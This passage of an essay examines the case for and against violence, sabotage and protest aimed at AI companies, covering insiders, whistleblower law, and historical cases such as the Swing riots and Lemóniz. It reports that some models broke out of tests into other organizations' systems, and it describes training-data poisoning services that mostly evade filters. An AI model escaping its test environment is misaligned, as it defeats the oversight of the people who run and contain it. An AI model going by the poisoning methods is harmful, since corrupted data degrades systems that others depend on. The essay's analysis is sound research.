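The law on defense of others generally allows force against someone who is about to harm another person, if the force is necessary and no greater than the threat requires. An executive asleep at home is not about to kill anyone. Any future catastrophe that followed from that person's decisions would also depend on years of later choices by engineers, investors, customers and governments. A firebomb also endangers everyone else in the house and next door.

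Some philosophers would drop the requirement that the harm be imminent. A prisoner whose captor plans to kill him next week may fight back today if today is his only chance. But this exception applies only when force is both necessary and effective, so the argument for violence still depends on the claims that institutions will fail and that the attack would work. If those claims don't hold up, the right to defend others can't justify the attack.

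People have used similar reasoning to justify murder before. In 1994, Paul Hill murdered an abortion doctor and the doctor's escort in Florida, and said he was defending unborn children. The judge did not let him argue at trial that the killings were justified. Many people who shared Hill's belief that abortion kills a person were horrified by what he did. People who fear human extinction can likewise condemn an attack on an AI company without giving up their belief.

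### The unilateralist's curse

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described another problem in a 2016 paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The curse arises when any member of a group can take an action alone and each has to judge whether it would do good. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most think it too risky to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and it soon becomes widely known. In effect, the most optimistic person decides for the group and is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

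The danger grows quickly with the number of people who fear extinction. Suppose that attacks on AI executives do more harm than good, and that each of these people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly concluding the opposite and acting on it. If *N* people decide independently, the probability that at least one of them attacks is 1 − 0.999^*N*, which is about 10% for 100 people, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.99% for 10,000.

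These numbers show that a large enough movement can produce an attacker even if almost all its members are sensible. They are not a forecast, because the one-in-a-thousand figure is invented and people who read the same books and forums do not decide independently.

Bostrom and his coauthors recommend that people in this position talk to one another, follow a joint decision, or at least consider that others with the same information have held back. Thousands of people have worried for years about extinction from AI, and nearly all of them have rejected violence. Someone who alone reaches the opposite conclusion should suspect that their own reasoning is wrong before assuming that everyone else is a coward.

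A defender of violence could object that AI companies also act unilaterally. Each decides for itself whether to build a technology that might endanger everybody, and the most optimistic company sets the pace. This criticism is fair, but it is a reason for governments to make the decision collectively rather than leave it to the angriest individual.

### What people who warn of extinction say about violence

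Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is probably the best-known person to argue that advanced AI will kill everyone if companies build it with anything like current methods. In a March 2023 article in *Time* magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, the computations that produce new models. Governments would have to track the specialized chips used for training and enforce the ban on everyone, including their own militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, he wrote, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

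Many readers took this as a call for violence, and in a sense it was one. Yudkowsky replied that he was describing how states would enforce a treaty, and he has rejected violence by individuals as wrong and useless. States can announce a rule in advance, apply it to everyone and let countries avoid attack by complying, none of which an individual with a firebomb can do. Stopping one company would also achieve nothing by his reasoning, because he thinks the technology will cause disaster no matter who builds it.

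The distinction is sound, but the airstrike is a harder case than Yudkowsky suggests in his reply. A treaty does not bind a country that never signed it, and international law forbids most attacks on other states without UN Security Council approval. A strike on such a country might therefore be illegal. Still, nothing in the proposal permits private citizens to use force.

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for an international treaty to pause development of the most powerful models and keeps its protests legal. Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban and uses civil disobedience. Both condemned the attack on Altman's home.

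Any group in their position would condemn it, if only to protect its reputation, so the statements alone prove little. Stop AI's behavior five months earlier, in November 2025, is better evidence. The group said that one of its founders had assaulted another member in a dispute over money and had renounced nonviolence. It warned the police and the AI companies that he might be dangerous, and OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside. Reporting a founder to the police embarrasses a small organization and loses it friends. The episode also shows that a nonviolent group can do little about a member who abandons nonviolence except warn people quickly.

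### Whether talk of extinction invites violence

After the firebombing, Altman published a blog post asking people to tone down their rhetoric against AI, The Next Web reported. The attack coincided with a critical profile of him in *The New Yorker*. Other critics more specifically blame people who warn of extinction. If a speaker tells a large audience that a few named executives are about to kill everyone's children, they argue, somebody will eventually conclude that those executives must be stopped by any means. Adding that violence is wrong doesn't help much, because a listener who believes the rest may think the speaker is timid or trying to avoid a lawsuit.

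This criticism deserves to be taken seriously. The document found on Moreno-Gama allegedly contained both a list of executives' names and a discussion of extinction. Large audiences also add risk for the same reason as in the unilateralist's curse, because the more people who could act, the more likely it is that at least one will. A speaker with a million listeners can expect some of them to be desperate or ill.

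Defenders of these warnings reply that people have to be able to describe a danger they believe is real. Climate scientists and doctors opposed to nuclear weapons have also said that millions could die, and a rule against frightening claims would silence them whether or not they were right. It would also be odd to expect only the AI companies' critics to avoid the subject, since Altman and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

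The industry's own rhetoric may make matters worse too. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports the view that describing AI as both inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. This is plausible, because a company that calls its product unstoppable is telling frightened people that lawful opposition is pointless. Most of the hostility to AI would also remain if people stopped talking about extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Americans' pessimism about AI generally comes from more immediate worries, such as automation at work and damage to human relationships.

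Neither side has evidence that a particular kind of speech causes attacks. But if the argument for violence needs all four of its premises, speakers can warn about extinction without supplying the others. They can say that AI may kill everyone but that laws could prevent it, and they can criticize an executive's decisions without calling the executive a murderer. Telling people that the situation is hopeless is probably more dangerous than warning them about extinction, and it is less accurate.

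### Blockades, hunger strikes and occupied offices

Many people who share these fears have protested without hurting anyone. Stop AI's members have repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, waited for the police and accepted arrest. These blockades fit the usual account of civil disobedience much better than anonymously putting traffic cones on driverless cars did.

Some of them faced trial for it and wanted to use the trial to put the danger of AI before a jury. The defense wanted Altman as a witness, and in November 2025 an investigator for the public defender's office served him with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theater.

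Protesters in this position often try to plead necessity, the defense that breaking the law prevented something worse. In California, defendants must show that they acted in an emergency, had no adequate legal alternative, created no greater danger than the one they were trying to prevent, and reasonably believed that their act was necessary. Courts have often refused to let climate protesters use this defense, reasoning that they could have voted, lobbied or sued. People who block an AI company's door face the same difficulty. Morally, however, they need much less justification than someone who throws a firebomb, because if they are wrong about AI, they have only delayed some employees.

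In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a Stop AI activist, began a hunger strike, which is normally a legal form of protest, outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. He continued for about a month, demanding that the company stop its race to build more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi began a similar strike outside Google DeepMind in London, with a narrower demand. He asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to commit to halting releases of new frontier models if the other leading companies did the same. Neither company agreed at the time. An attack on a single company fails to stop the race because its competitors can continue. Trazzi's demand at least addressed this problem, since the halt would have taken effect only if the competitors stopped too.

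The best-known occupations of technology company offices were over business with Israel, not extinction. In April 2024, Google employees sat in at offices in New York and California, including that of the head of its cloud business, to protest a contract to supply computing and AI services to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine of them. In August 2025, police arrested seven people, including current and former Microsoft workers, after protesters entered the office of the company's president over its business with the Israeli military. Employees who protest this way risk being fired as well as convicted of trespass. Google fired about 50 people over the 2024 protests, including some who, according to the organizers, had not taken part.

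## Insiders who lose faith in oversight

The Google and Microsoft workers who occupied their employers' offices were insiders, meaning employees or contractors with trusted access to an organization's systems, sites or secrets. An insider who thinks an AI company is endangering the public can object to a manager, sign a letter with colleagues, refuse to do the work, resign, report to the authorities under legal protection, leak documents, or sabotage the work. These options run roughly from mild to drastic, though people skip steps.

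### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the best-known account of such choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organization gets worse, its members can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty makes people put off leaving, which gives complaints time to work. A complaint also carries more weight if the person making it might leave. But the people who care most tend to leave first, so the organization loses its best critics.

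Leaving an AI company solves less than leaving most organizations. A customer who gives up on a bad make of car no longer has to drive one, but a researcher who quits for fear of human extinction still faces that risk. Hirschman saw that people cannot escape something that affects everybody by leaving, and that this can persuade them to stay because they think things would be worse without them. Some safety researchers give that reason for working at companies whose products frighten them.

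A saboteur stays and pretends to be loyal instead of resigning (exit) or complaining (voice). Sabotage is likely to tempt people most when they think that complaining is useless and that resigning would change nothing, which is a workplace form of institutional closure.

### From an objection to a refusal

Outsiders rarely hear about internal objections unless something goes wrong. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it did not fire her because of her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that this uncertainty is enough to discourage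 others from objecting.

A protest letter is safer for each signer when many people sign it. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees asked their chief executive to cancel Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. About a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and other companies took over the work. Google also promised that month not to build AI for weapons, but it withdrew the promise in 2025.

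Google employees had less success against Project Nimbus, the Israeli government contract behind the 2024 sit-ins. Workers had opposed the contract since 2021, but Google kept it. Nimbus was worth $1.2 billion to Google and Amazon together, far more than Maven was at first. That fits Pi and colleagues' finding that a protest's success depends partly on what the institution stands to gain or lose.

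More recent letters have concerned the dangers of AI itself. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that whistleblower laws did not help, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. Appealing to a government rather than an employer makes sense if competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone.

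A resignation can also be a complaint. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who trained new models at Anthropic, resigned publicly on September 8, 2026. *Anthropic Researcher Quits Over ‘Out-of-Control’ AI Fears* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that Coxon had moved from OpenAI earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He still thought its safety efforts were earnest, but he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

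Protected disclosure means reporting to someone the law designates, usually a regulator, with legal protection against retaliation. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. Some whistleblowers also leak to the press. Frances Haugen copied thousands of Facebook's internal documents in 2021 and gave them to both the SEC and *The Wall Street Journal*.

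The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it. In May that year, the news site Vox published leaked copies of OpenAI's exit documents. The leak led the company to say within days that it would not take back anyone's shares.

Refusing to work can also succeed when the workers are hard to replace. In 2018, Bloomberg reported, a group of Google engineers openly declined to build a security feature the company needed for sensitive military contracts, and managers postponed it. Later researchers added a quieter response to Hirschman's scheme, "neglect", where an employee stays but puts less effort into the work. Neglect becomes sabotage if the employee does the work badly on purpose.

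At least one company has accused an AI researcher of sabotage. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for what it called malicious interference with a model's training, then sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). Chinese press reports suggested a dispute over computing resources. ByteDance said its commercial products were unaffected and online estimates of the damage were greatly exaggerated. Nothing in its account suggests that he was trying to protect anyone from AI.

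### Whether an insider would skip disclosure

Veilleux-Lepage thinks that an AI researcher who loses faith in oversight might go straight to disruption instead of leaking information first. He compares such a researcher with Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, who leaked secrets because they felt complicit in serious wrongs. Leakers expect some institution to correct the problem once people know the truth, but a researcher who thinks disaster is near may believe that no institution can react in time. Snowden and Manning also exposed harm that was already happening and that people could understand, whereas the AI researcher fears an irreversible harm that has not happened yet. Veilleux-Lepage argues that both differences make disclosure less attractive and disruption more so.

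When his article appeared in 2026, he knew of no disenchanted AI researcher who had committed or planned political violence, and no such case appears to have come to light since. The ByteDance intern's alleged sabotage is not such a case, because it was not violent and no one has shown that it was political.

The arrest of an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 does not change this either. Prosecutors accuse the engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (ABC News, 2026) reports that officials believe he wanted to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, but that does not explain what he wanted them for. *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has pleaded not guilty to one count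 of secret recording. His trial will begin on January 20, 2027.

Prosecutors have mentioned Alfozan's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family but have not charged him with espionage. On November 24, the judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). His lawyer says prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that nobody should assume the investigation is over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). No motive has been established, and nothing public connects the case with fear of AI.

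Coxon is a better test, because his beliefs were close to those Veilleux-Lepage describes. He thought AI could be out of control by the end of 2027, and as someone who trained models he presumably had the access and skill to disrupt the work. He chose instead to resign and explain why on X, where his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his warning.

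Institutions also reacted quickly to his resignation. Two days later, three senators from both parties were drafting an AI safety bill largely because of his departure, according to unnamed sources cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The bill may never become law, but sabotage at one company could not have produced the industry-wide slowdown he wanted.

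Veilleux-Lepage's second point is also somewhat weaker now. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and entered other organizations' computers. Insiders who warn about loss of control can now cite real events, which makes their disclosures easier for the public to understand.

None of this rules the hypothesis out. Coxon is known because he spoke, while a careful saboteur would try to make the damage look like an ordinary bug. The absence of known attackers is also weaker evidence than it seems. If each of the 1,100 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* independently had about a 1 in 370 chance of turning to violence, there would be three attackers on average, but still a 5% chance of none ((1 − 1/370)^1,100 ≈ 0.05). The signers are also the wrong group to count, since people who sign a letter to the government presumably still hope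 that it will act.

The argument is most useful for explaining when an insider would become dangerous. Many AI researchers fear that a catastrophe is near, so that fear is evidently not enough. The insider would also have to believe that nobody with power will listen and that damaging one company would help. Coxon's case gives other insiders a reason to think that someone with power might listen.

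### Poisoned data and crawler traps

Some people are already trying to disrupt AI by nonviolent technical means. AI companies collect much of their training data with crawlers, programs that copy web pages. A crawler trap, or tarpit, wastes a crawler's time by serving it an endless maze of generated pages. Data poisoning means planting material that will make a model worse if its developers train on it. A poisoning service supplies text and code that look normal but contain errors. Artists can also "cloak" images, changing them slightly so that a model learns the wrong thing from them.

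Most people who poison AI training data are artists, website owners and independent programmers. Academic researchers built two of the best-known image tools, Glaze and Nightshade. One poisoning service, Poison Fountain, may come from inside the industry. In January 2026 The Register reported that its anonymous creators described themselves as employees of major US technology companies who regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity. If that is true, they are the closest match to Veilleux-Lepage's hypothetical insider, because they chose disruption over disclosure. But an anonymous group opposed to AI has an obvious reason to claim inside knowledge.

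Whether these methods count as sabotage depends on how people use them. A website owner who sets a trap on their own site for crawlers that ignore instructions to stay out is mainly defending property. Spreading false code across the web to damage models is sabotage, although the law on this is unsettled.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities to measure how common such actions are and how far their output spreads. They identified 3,312 actions against AI that people discussed or reported. In the communities devoted to the conflict over AI, 55.8% of the actions were aimed at crawlers or training data, mostly through image cloaking, and only 4.6% involved data poisoning. Reddit users who posted about taking action were less likely than others in the same community to post abuse, which supports McCauley and Moskalenko's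 view that extreme opinions and extreme acts belong on separate pyramids.

The researchers then traced the output of one poisoning service and two crawler traps. They found 564 distinct documents from these sources in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. One page from a trap had also reached FineWeb, a training dataset. Common Crawl holds billions of pages, so these documents were a tiny part of it.

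Developers filter such archives before training, and Zhang and colleagues tested how well this works. Of the code samples from Poison Fountain, 66.5% contained invented facts, misused commands or broken logic. A widely used set of filters still accepted 93.6% of the samples, compared with 95.0% of real code, because it checks the code's form but not its correctness.

These figures show where the material went, not whether any model got worse. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier research in which 250 documents, fewer than the 564 here, were enough to plant a hidden behavior in a model, but researchers had designed all of those documents to teach the same behavior. A few hundred pages of unrelated errors would probably have much less effect, since the ordinary web is already full of mistakes.

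### Angry and displaced workers

A warehouse worker with a grievance about pay and a researcher who fears human extinction have very different motives, but both have access to their workplaces. In April 2026 a fire destroyed much of a 1.2-million-square-foot warehouse in Ontario, California, that held goods for the paper company Kimberly-Clark, causing an estimated $500 million in damage. Federal prosecutors allege that Chamel Abdulkarim, who worked there for a logistics company, set the fire while filming himself and complaining about wages. They also allege that he compared what he did to the killing of Brian Thompson.

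Nothing in the allegations concerns AI. Veilleux-Lepage acknowledges this but treats the case as a model of what might happen if a worker blamed automation instead of low pay. That could happen, but workplace violence long predates AI. American workers suffered an average of 1.3 million nonfatal violent crimes a year at work from 2015 to 2019, according to federal statistics. Even a few hundred more attacks by people angry about automation would not be noticeable in that total, so investigators would have to establish the motive case by case.

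Surveys that report widespread "sabotage" of AI by office workers describe something much milder. In 2025, Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, reported that 31% of employees admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI strategy, but its examples of sabotage included refusing to use AI tools. An accountant who ignores a chatbot has damaged nothing and may simply find it unreliable. Writer also has a commercial interest in telling executives that they need help with staff who resist AI. Most of what the survey found is closer to what Hirschman called voice, or to neglect, than to sabotage.

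### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower law matters a great deal to a researcher deciding whether to report a danger, though it offers little to someone who wants higher wages. Ordinary US whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report violations of the law, and releasing a dangerous AI model may not be illegal.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars companies that build the most powerful AI models from punishing employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also protects employees who report violations of SB 53 itself. The largest companies must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections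 cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

A 2019 European Union (EU) directive protects a wider group of people, including contractors and former employees, and has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2, 2026. They can report to their employer or to the authorities. The directive also protects some disclosures to the public, for instance when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent. The AI Office, which supervises the largest models for the EU, opened an anonymous channel for reports in November 2025. Someone in San Francisco can send it a tip but would probably struggle to use European law against an American employer.

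U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect AI workers anywhere in the United States who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Twenty-two groups have endorsed it, according to Grassley's office (*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, including for contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The bill and the amendment were both still proposals in August, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

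Nondisclosure agreements have legal limits too. The SEC bars companies from using them to stop people from reporting possible violations of securities law. A 2016 federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. SB 53 and the EU directive override agreements that would prevent the reports those laws protect. None of these American rules gives employees a general right to tell a journalist about a danger that breaks no law.

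### One warning under three laws

In one of the summer's incidents, a model broke out of a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an OpenAI employee had foreseen it. A similar invented case shows how the three laws differ. An engineer at a California company tests a new model for dangerous behavior and finds that it can probably escape its test environment and break into other companies' computers. She expects about $20 million in damage and no deaths. Her manager decides to continue the tests, and she has signed a nondisclosure agreement.

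| What she does | California's SB 53 | EU rules, if she worked in the EU | Proposed US Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a senior manager | Protected if she reasonably fears a catastrophe or a breach of SB 53 | Protected if she reasonably suspects a breach of EU law | Protected if she reasonably believes the danger is substantial and specific |
| Tells a public authority | Same test | Same test | Same test |
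| Tells a journalist | Not protected | Protected only in limited circumstances | Not protected |
| Deletes the model | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

SB 53 covers her because her job is to assess risk, but $20 million in damage is only 2% of the law's threshold. She would have to argue that a model with this ability could also cause a billion-dollar disaster. That belief may be reasonable, but she might have to defend it in court after losing her job. A colleague who trained the model and noticed the same problem would probably have no protection under SB 53, because assessing risk was not part of his job.

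In Paris, she would need to suspect a breach. That might not be hard, because the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from their most powerful models, so ignoring her finding could itself be a breach. The proposed US Act would fit her case best, because she could report the danger without first working out which law it broke or whether it might kill 50 people.

All three laws govern what her employer may do to her afterward. They give her no power to stop the test, and a regulator who reads her report may have none either. Neither SB 53 nor the proposed Act would protect her if she posted her warning on X, as Coxon did. Coxon had already resigned and had no job to lose, but a company can still sue a former employee for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

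## Whether sabotage and violence achieve their aims

People who attack a technology may want to delay it, change the law or win over the public. An attack can achieve one of these aims and fail at the others.

### Threshing machines after 1830

The Swing riots probably slowed the spread of threshing machines. In the 2017 version of their study, Caprettini and Voth reported that adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in areas that had riots. This result deserves less confidence than their findings about what caused the riots, because the 2020 journal version leaves it out of the main text.

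According to Collins, a historian of English farming, the delay began when many farmers put their machines away after the riots, to placate the laborers or because their landlords told them to. Later, many threshed only their wheat by machine and kept the flail, the traditional hand tool, for barley. Collins writes that employers were still applying the lessons of 1830 in the 1860s.

Besides fearing riots, farmers had a financial reason to keep the flail. Parishes had to support laborers who had no work, so a machine that saved a farmer wages could raise his local taxes. Collins quotes a Northamptonshire farmer who hardly ever used a machine because his parish had always been short of work. Riots were also likely in such parishes, so surplus labor may explain some of the slow adoption that Caprettini and Voth found. Collins links the faster spread of the machines after 1835 to farms' growing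 need for workers, and later to laborers leaving the countryside.

Even so, the rioters seem to have won some extra winters of threshing, though the courts hanged or transported hundreds of them.

Handloom weavers in Lancashire had less success. Griffin reports that they broke about 1,000 power looms in three days in April 1826. The number of power looms in Britain still rose from roughly 55,000 in 1829 to 100,000 in 1833. The outcomes probably differed because a farmer with plenty of cheap labor could give up his threshing machine at little cost, while a mill owner who gave up power looms would have lost his customers to other mills.

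### The Lemóniz nuclear plant

The strongest case that violence works is a nuclear power station at Lemóniz, on Spain's Basque coast, that never opened. The electricity company Iberduero began building it about ten miles from Bilbao in 1972, during Franco's dictatorship. According to Serra Riera's *La central nuclear de Lemoiz y la formación del ecologismo vasco (1972-1987)* (2026), the local council made its permit conditional on an evacuation plan, which did not exist until 1981.

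Lawful opposition to the plant was widespread, but construction continued throughout. On July 14, 1977, between 150,000 and 200,000 people marched through Bilbao. In March 1980, 233 elected officials from 101 municipalities demanded that work stop, and in June the Basque Parliament approved a referendum on the plant, but it was never held.

ETA, an armed group that wanted an independent Basque state, began attacking the Lemoniz nuclear power plant project in 1977. A bomb in March 1978 killed two workers, Andrés Guerra and Alberto Negro, according to the entry *Lemoniz Nuclear Power Plant* in the Basque encyclopedia Auñamendi Eusko Entziklopedia. In June 1979 another bomb killed a third worker, Ángel Baños, who apparently had not heard the warning. In January 1981 ETA kidnapped the chief engineer, José María Ryan, gave Iberduero a week to demolish the plant, and then murdered him.

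Iberduero suspended work on the nearly finished plant, and employees stayed away under threat until spring 1982, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Spanish nuclear power plant short-circuited by Basque terrorists*. But Serra Riera writes that in March 1982 the Basque government, the Spanish government and the company were completing an agreement to start the plant. On May 5, ETA killed Ángel Pascual, who had taken over from Ryan. The plant had still not opened that October, when the Socialists won the national election after promising a nuclear moratorium. The moratorium of 1984 ended the project.

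Accounts differ on what caused this outcome. The Basque encyclopedia says that violence achieved what popular pressure had not. The Global Nonviolent Action Database credits a citizens' campaign but acknowledges that ETA's attacks set back construction. For Spain as a whole, *¿España nuclearizada?*, by de la Torre and Rubio-Varas, concludes that money mattered more than environmental or political concerns. The electricity companies had planned about 22,000 megawatts of nuclear power and borrowed heavily to build it. Demand then fell short of the forecasts, and the moratorium cut the plan to 7,500 megawatts while the state rescued the companies from their debts.

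The moratorium also stopped reactors that ETA had not attacked. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Spain's Nuclear History* lists five cancelled reactors, only two of which were at Lemóniz. This suggests that Spain would have cut its nuclear program even without the killings. But other nearly finished Spanish reactors did go into service in the 1980s. If ETA had not killed Ryan and Pascual, Lemóniz might well have been running before the moratorium began. The murders were therefore probably decisive for this plant, though not for Spanish nuclear policy.

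ETA killed five people over Lemóniz. The Civil Guard, a Spanish police force, shot dead a protester, Gladys del Estal, at an antinuclear rally in 1979. Electricity customers paid the companies more than €5.7 billion in compensation for the moratorium through their bills until 2015, according to Fundación Renovables' *The Future of Nuclear Energy in Spain* (2025).

The killings also damaged the movement they were meant to help. Ryan's murder provoked a general strike against ETA, and 40,000 people demonstrated in Vitoria. Serra Riera reports that some antinuclear activists left the movement in response. In 1983 the remaining committees blamed their decline partly on the armed campaign, which they thought had taken away their independence.

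Opponents of other nuclear plants won without killing anyone. Iberduero also wanted to build a plant at Deba, on the same coast. Residents collected signatures and held public talks, the town council published a critical report, and the provincial government commissioned a study and then opposed the plant. The company withdrew in 1976. Farther south, the town of Peñíscola won a case in Spain's Supreme Court in 1973 against a plant that threatened its farming and tourism. These projects were at a much earlier stage than Lemóniz, so they were cheaper to abandon.

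Lemóniz is famous because the plant never opened, and a list of famous cases will make violence look more effective than it is. ETA's later campaigns had mixed results. In 1992, after ETA attacks and a lawful campaign, the authorities rerouted part of a motorway through the Leitzaran valley. In December 2008, ETA murdered Ignacio Uría, a businessman whose company was working on a high-speed railway, but construction continued.

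### The riots and the Reform Act

The Swing riots may also have helped change Britain's constitution. In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), the economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck studied the 1831 general election, which gave the Whigs the majority they needed to pass the Reform Act of 1832. The Act abolished many seats with hardly any voters and gave the vote to more middle-class men.

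Aidt and Franck counted the riots within ten kilometers of each of 244 English constituencies and found that supporters of reform won a larger share of the seats where there had been more riots nearby. Voters in those places may already have been turning toward reform for other reasons, so the economists also used each constituency's distance from the first outbreaks in Kent as an instrumental variable, like the clay soil in the study of threshing machines. They concluded that seeing violence firsthand had persuaded some voters to accept reform as the safer choice.

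If they are right, the violence changed policy but did little for the people who took part. Most farm laborers did not get the vote until 1884. Two years after the Reform Act, the new Parliament passed the New Poor Law, which restricted the relief that unemployed laborers could receive outside a workhouse. The rioters had demanded more relief, but the voters they frightened decided which concession to make.

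### Genetically modified crops in Britain

Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops in Britain, some of whom destroyed crops, got almost everything they wanted. Activists began pulling up trial plots in the late 1990s. In July 1999 Greenpeace members led by the organization's British director, Peter Melchett, cut down part of a field of GM maize in Norfolk and waited for the police. A jury acquitted all 28 defendants of criminal damage in September 2000. By 2004 the companies had given up on growing GM crops commercially in Britain, and nobody did so for at least the next two decades.

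The order of events suggests that shoppers mattered more than saboteurs. The supermarket chain Iceland announced in 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own products. Most of its larger competitors followed in 1999, after months of alarming newspaper coverage, and several had committed to this before the Norfolk action. By June 1999, enough European governments were blocking new approvals to create an unofficial EU moratorium. With few buyers for the food and no new approvals, companies had little reason to plant GM crops, even if nobody damaged their fields.

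Sabotage also failed to stop the most important trials. Between 1999 and 2003 the British government paid for large experiments on how GM crops affected farmland wildlife. Activists wrecked some of the fields, but the researchers still obtained results from roughly 60 to 70 fields of each crop. They found that GM beet and oilseed rape, sprayed as farmers would spray them, left fewer weeds and seeds for wildlife than conventional crops did, while GM maize did better than conventional maize. The beet and rape results were some of the best evidence for the activists' side, and they would have been lost if activists had destroyed all the fields. The government then refused to allow the GM beet and rape. It approved the maize with conditions in March 2004, but the developer, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks as uneconomic.

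Crop destruction kept GM crops in the news, and the Norfolk trial gave Greenpeace a sympathetic audience. The destruction also made research expensive. When a publicly funded institute in Hertfordshire grew experimental GM wheat in 2012, protecting the field cost more than the research. The institute could afford this less easily than a large seed company could.

### What attacks do to public opinion

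A violent minority can make the rest of a movement look reasonable or make all of it look dangerous. Researchers call either result a radical flank effect.

*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group campaigning for animal rights or against climate change, and some also read about a second group in the same movement. They supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property or violence, but not when it only made radical demands. The description of the moderate group was the same in every version, so the group apparently gained support by contrast with the radical one.

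However, the participants were judging a group, and support for a group can rise while support for its cause falls. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments on movements that included animal rights and opposition to abortion. People supported a movement less after reading that its members had blocked a highway or vandalized property. The two sets of findings are compatible if an extreme act reduces support for the people who commit it but increases support for another group that the public can distinguish from them. The public may be unable to make that distinction after an anonymous attack.

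Most evidence from outside the laboratory concerns disruption rather than violence. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have increased their support. The change is small, and the survey had no comparison group of people who had not heard about the protest. The protesters' tactic of sitting on motorway gantries is also very different from shooting at somebody's house, so the result may not apply to violence.

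Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examines violent and nonviolent Black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests moved toward the Democrats, the party that had passed the Civil Rights Act, by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in presidential elections. Newspapers covered these protests as a civil rights issue, especially when police or white mobs attacked the marchers. When protesters started the violence, coverage shifted to crime and disorder.

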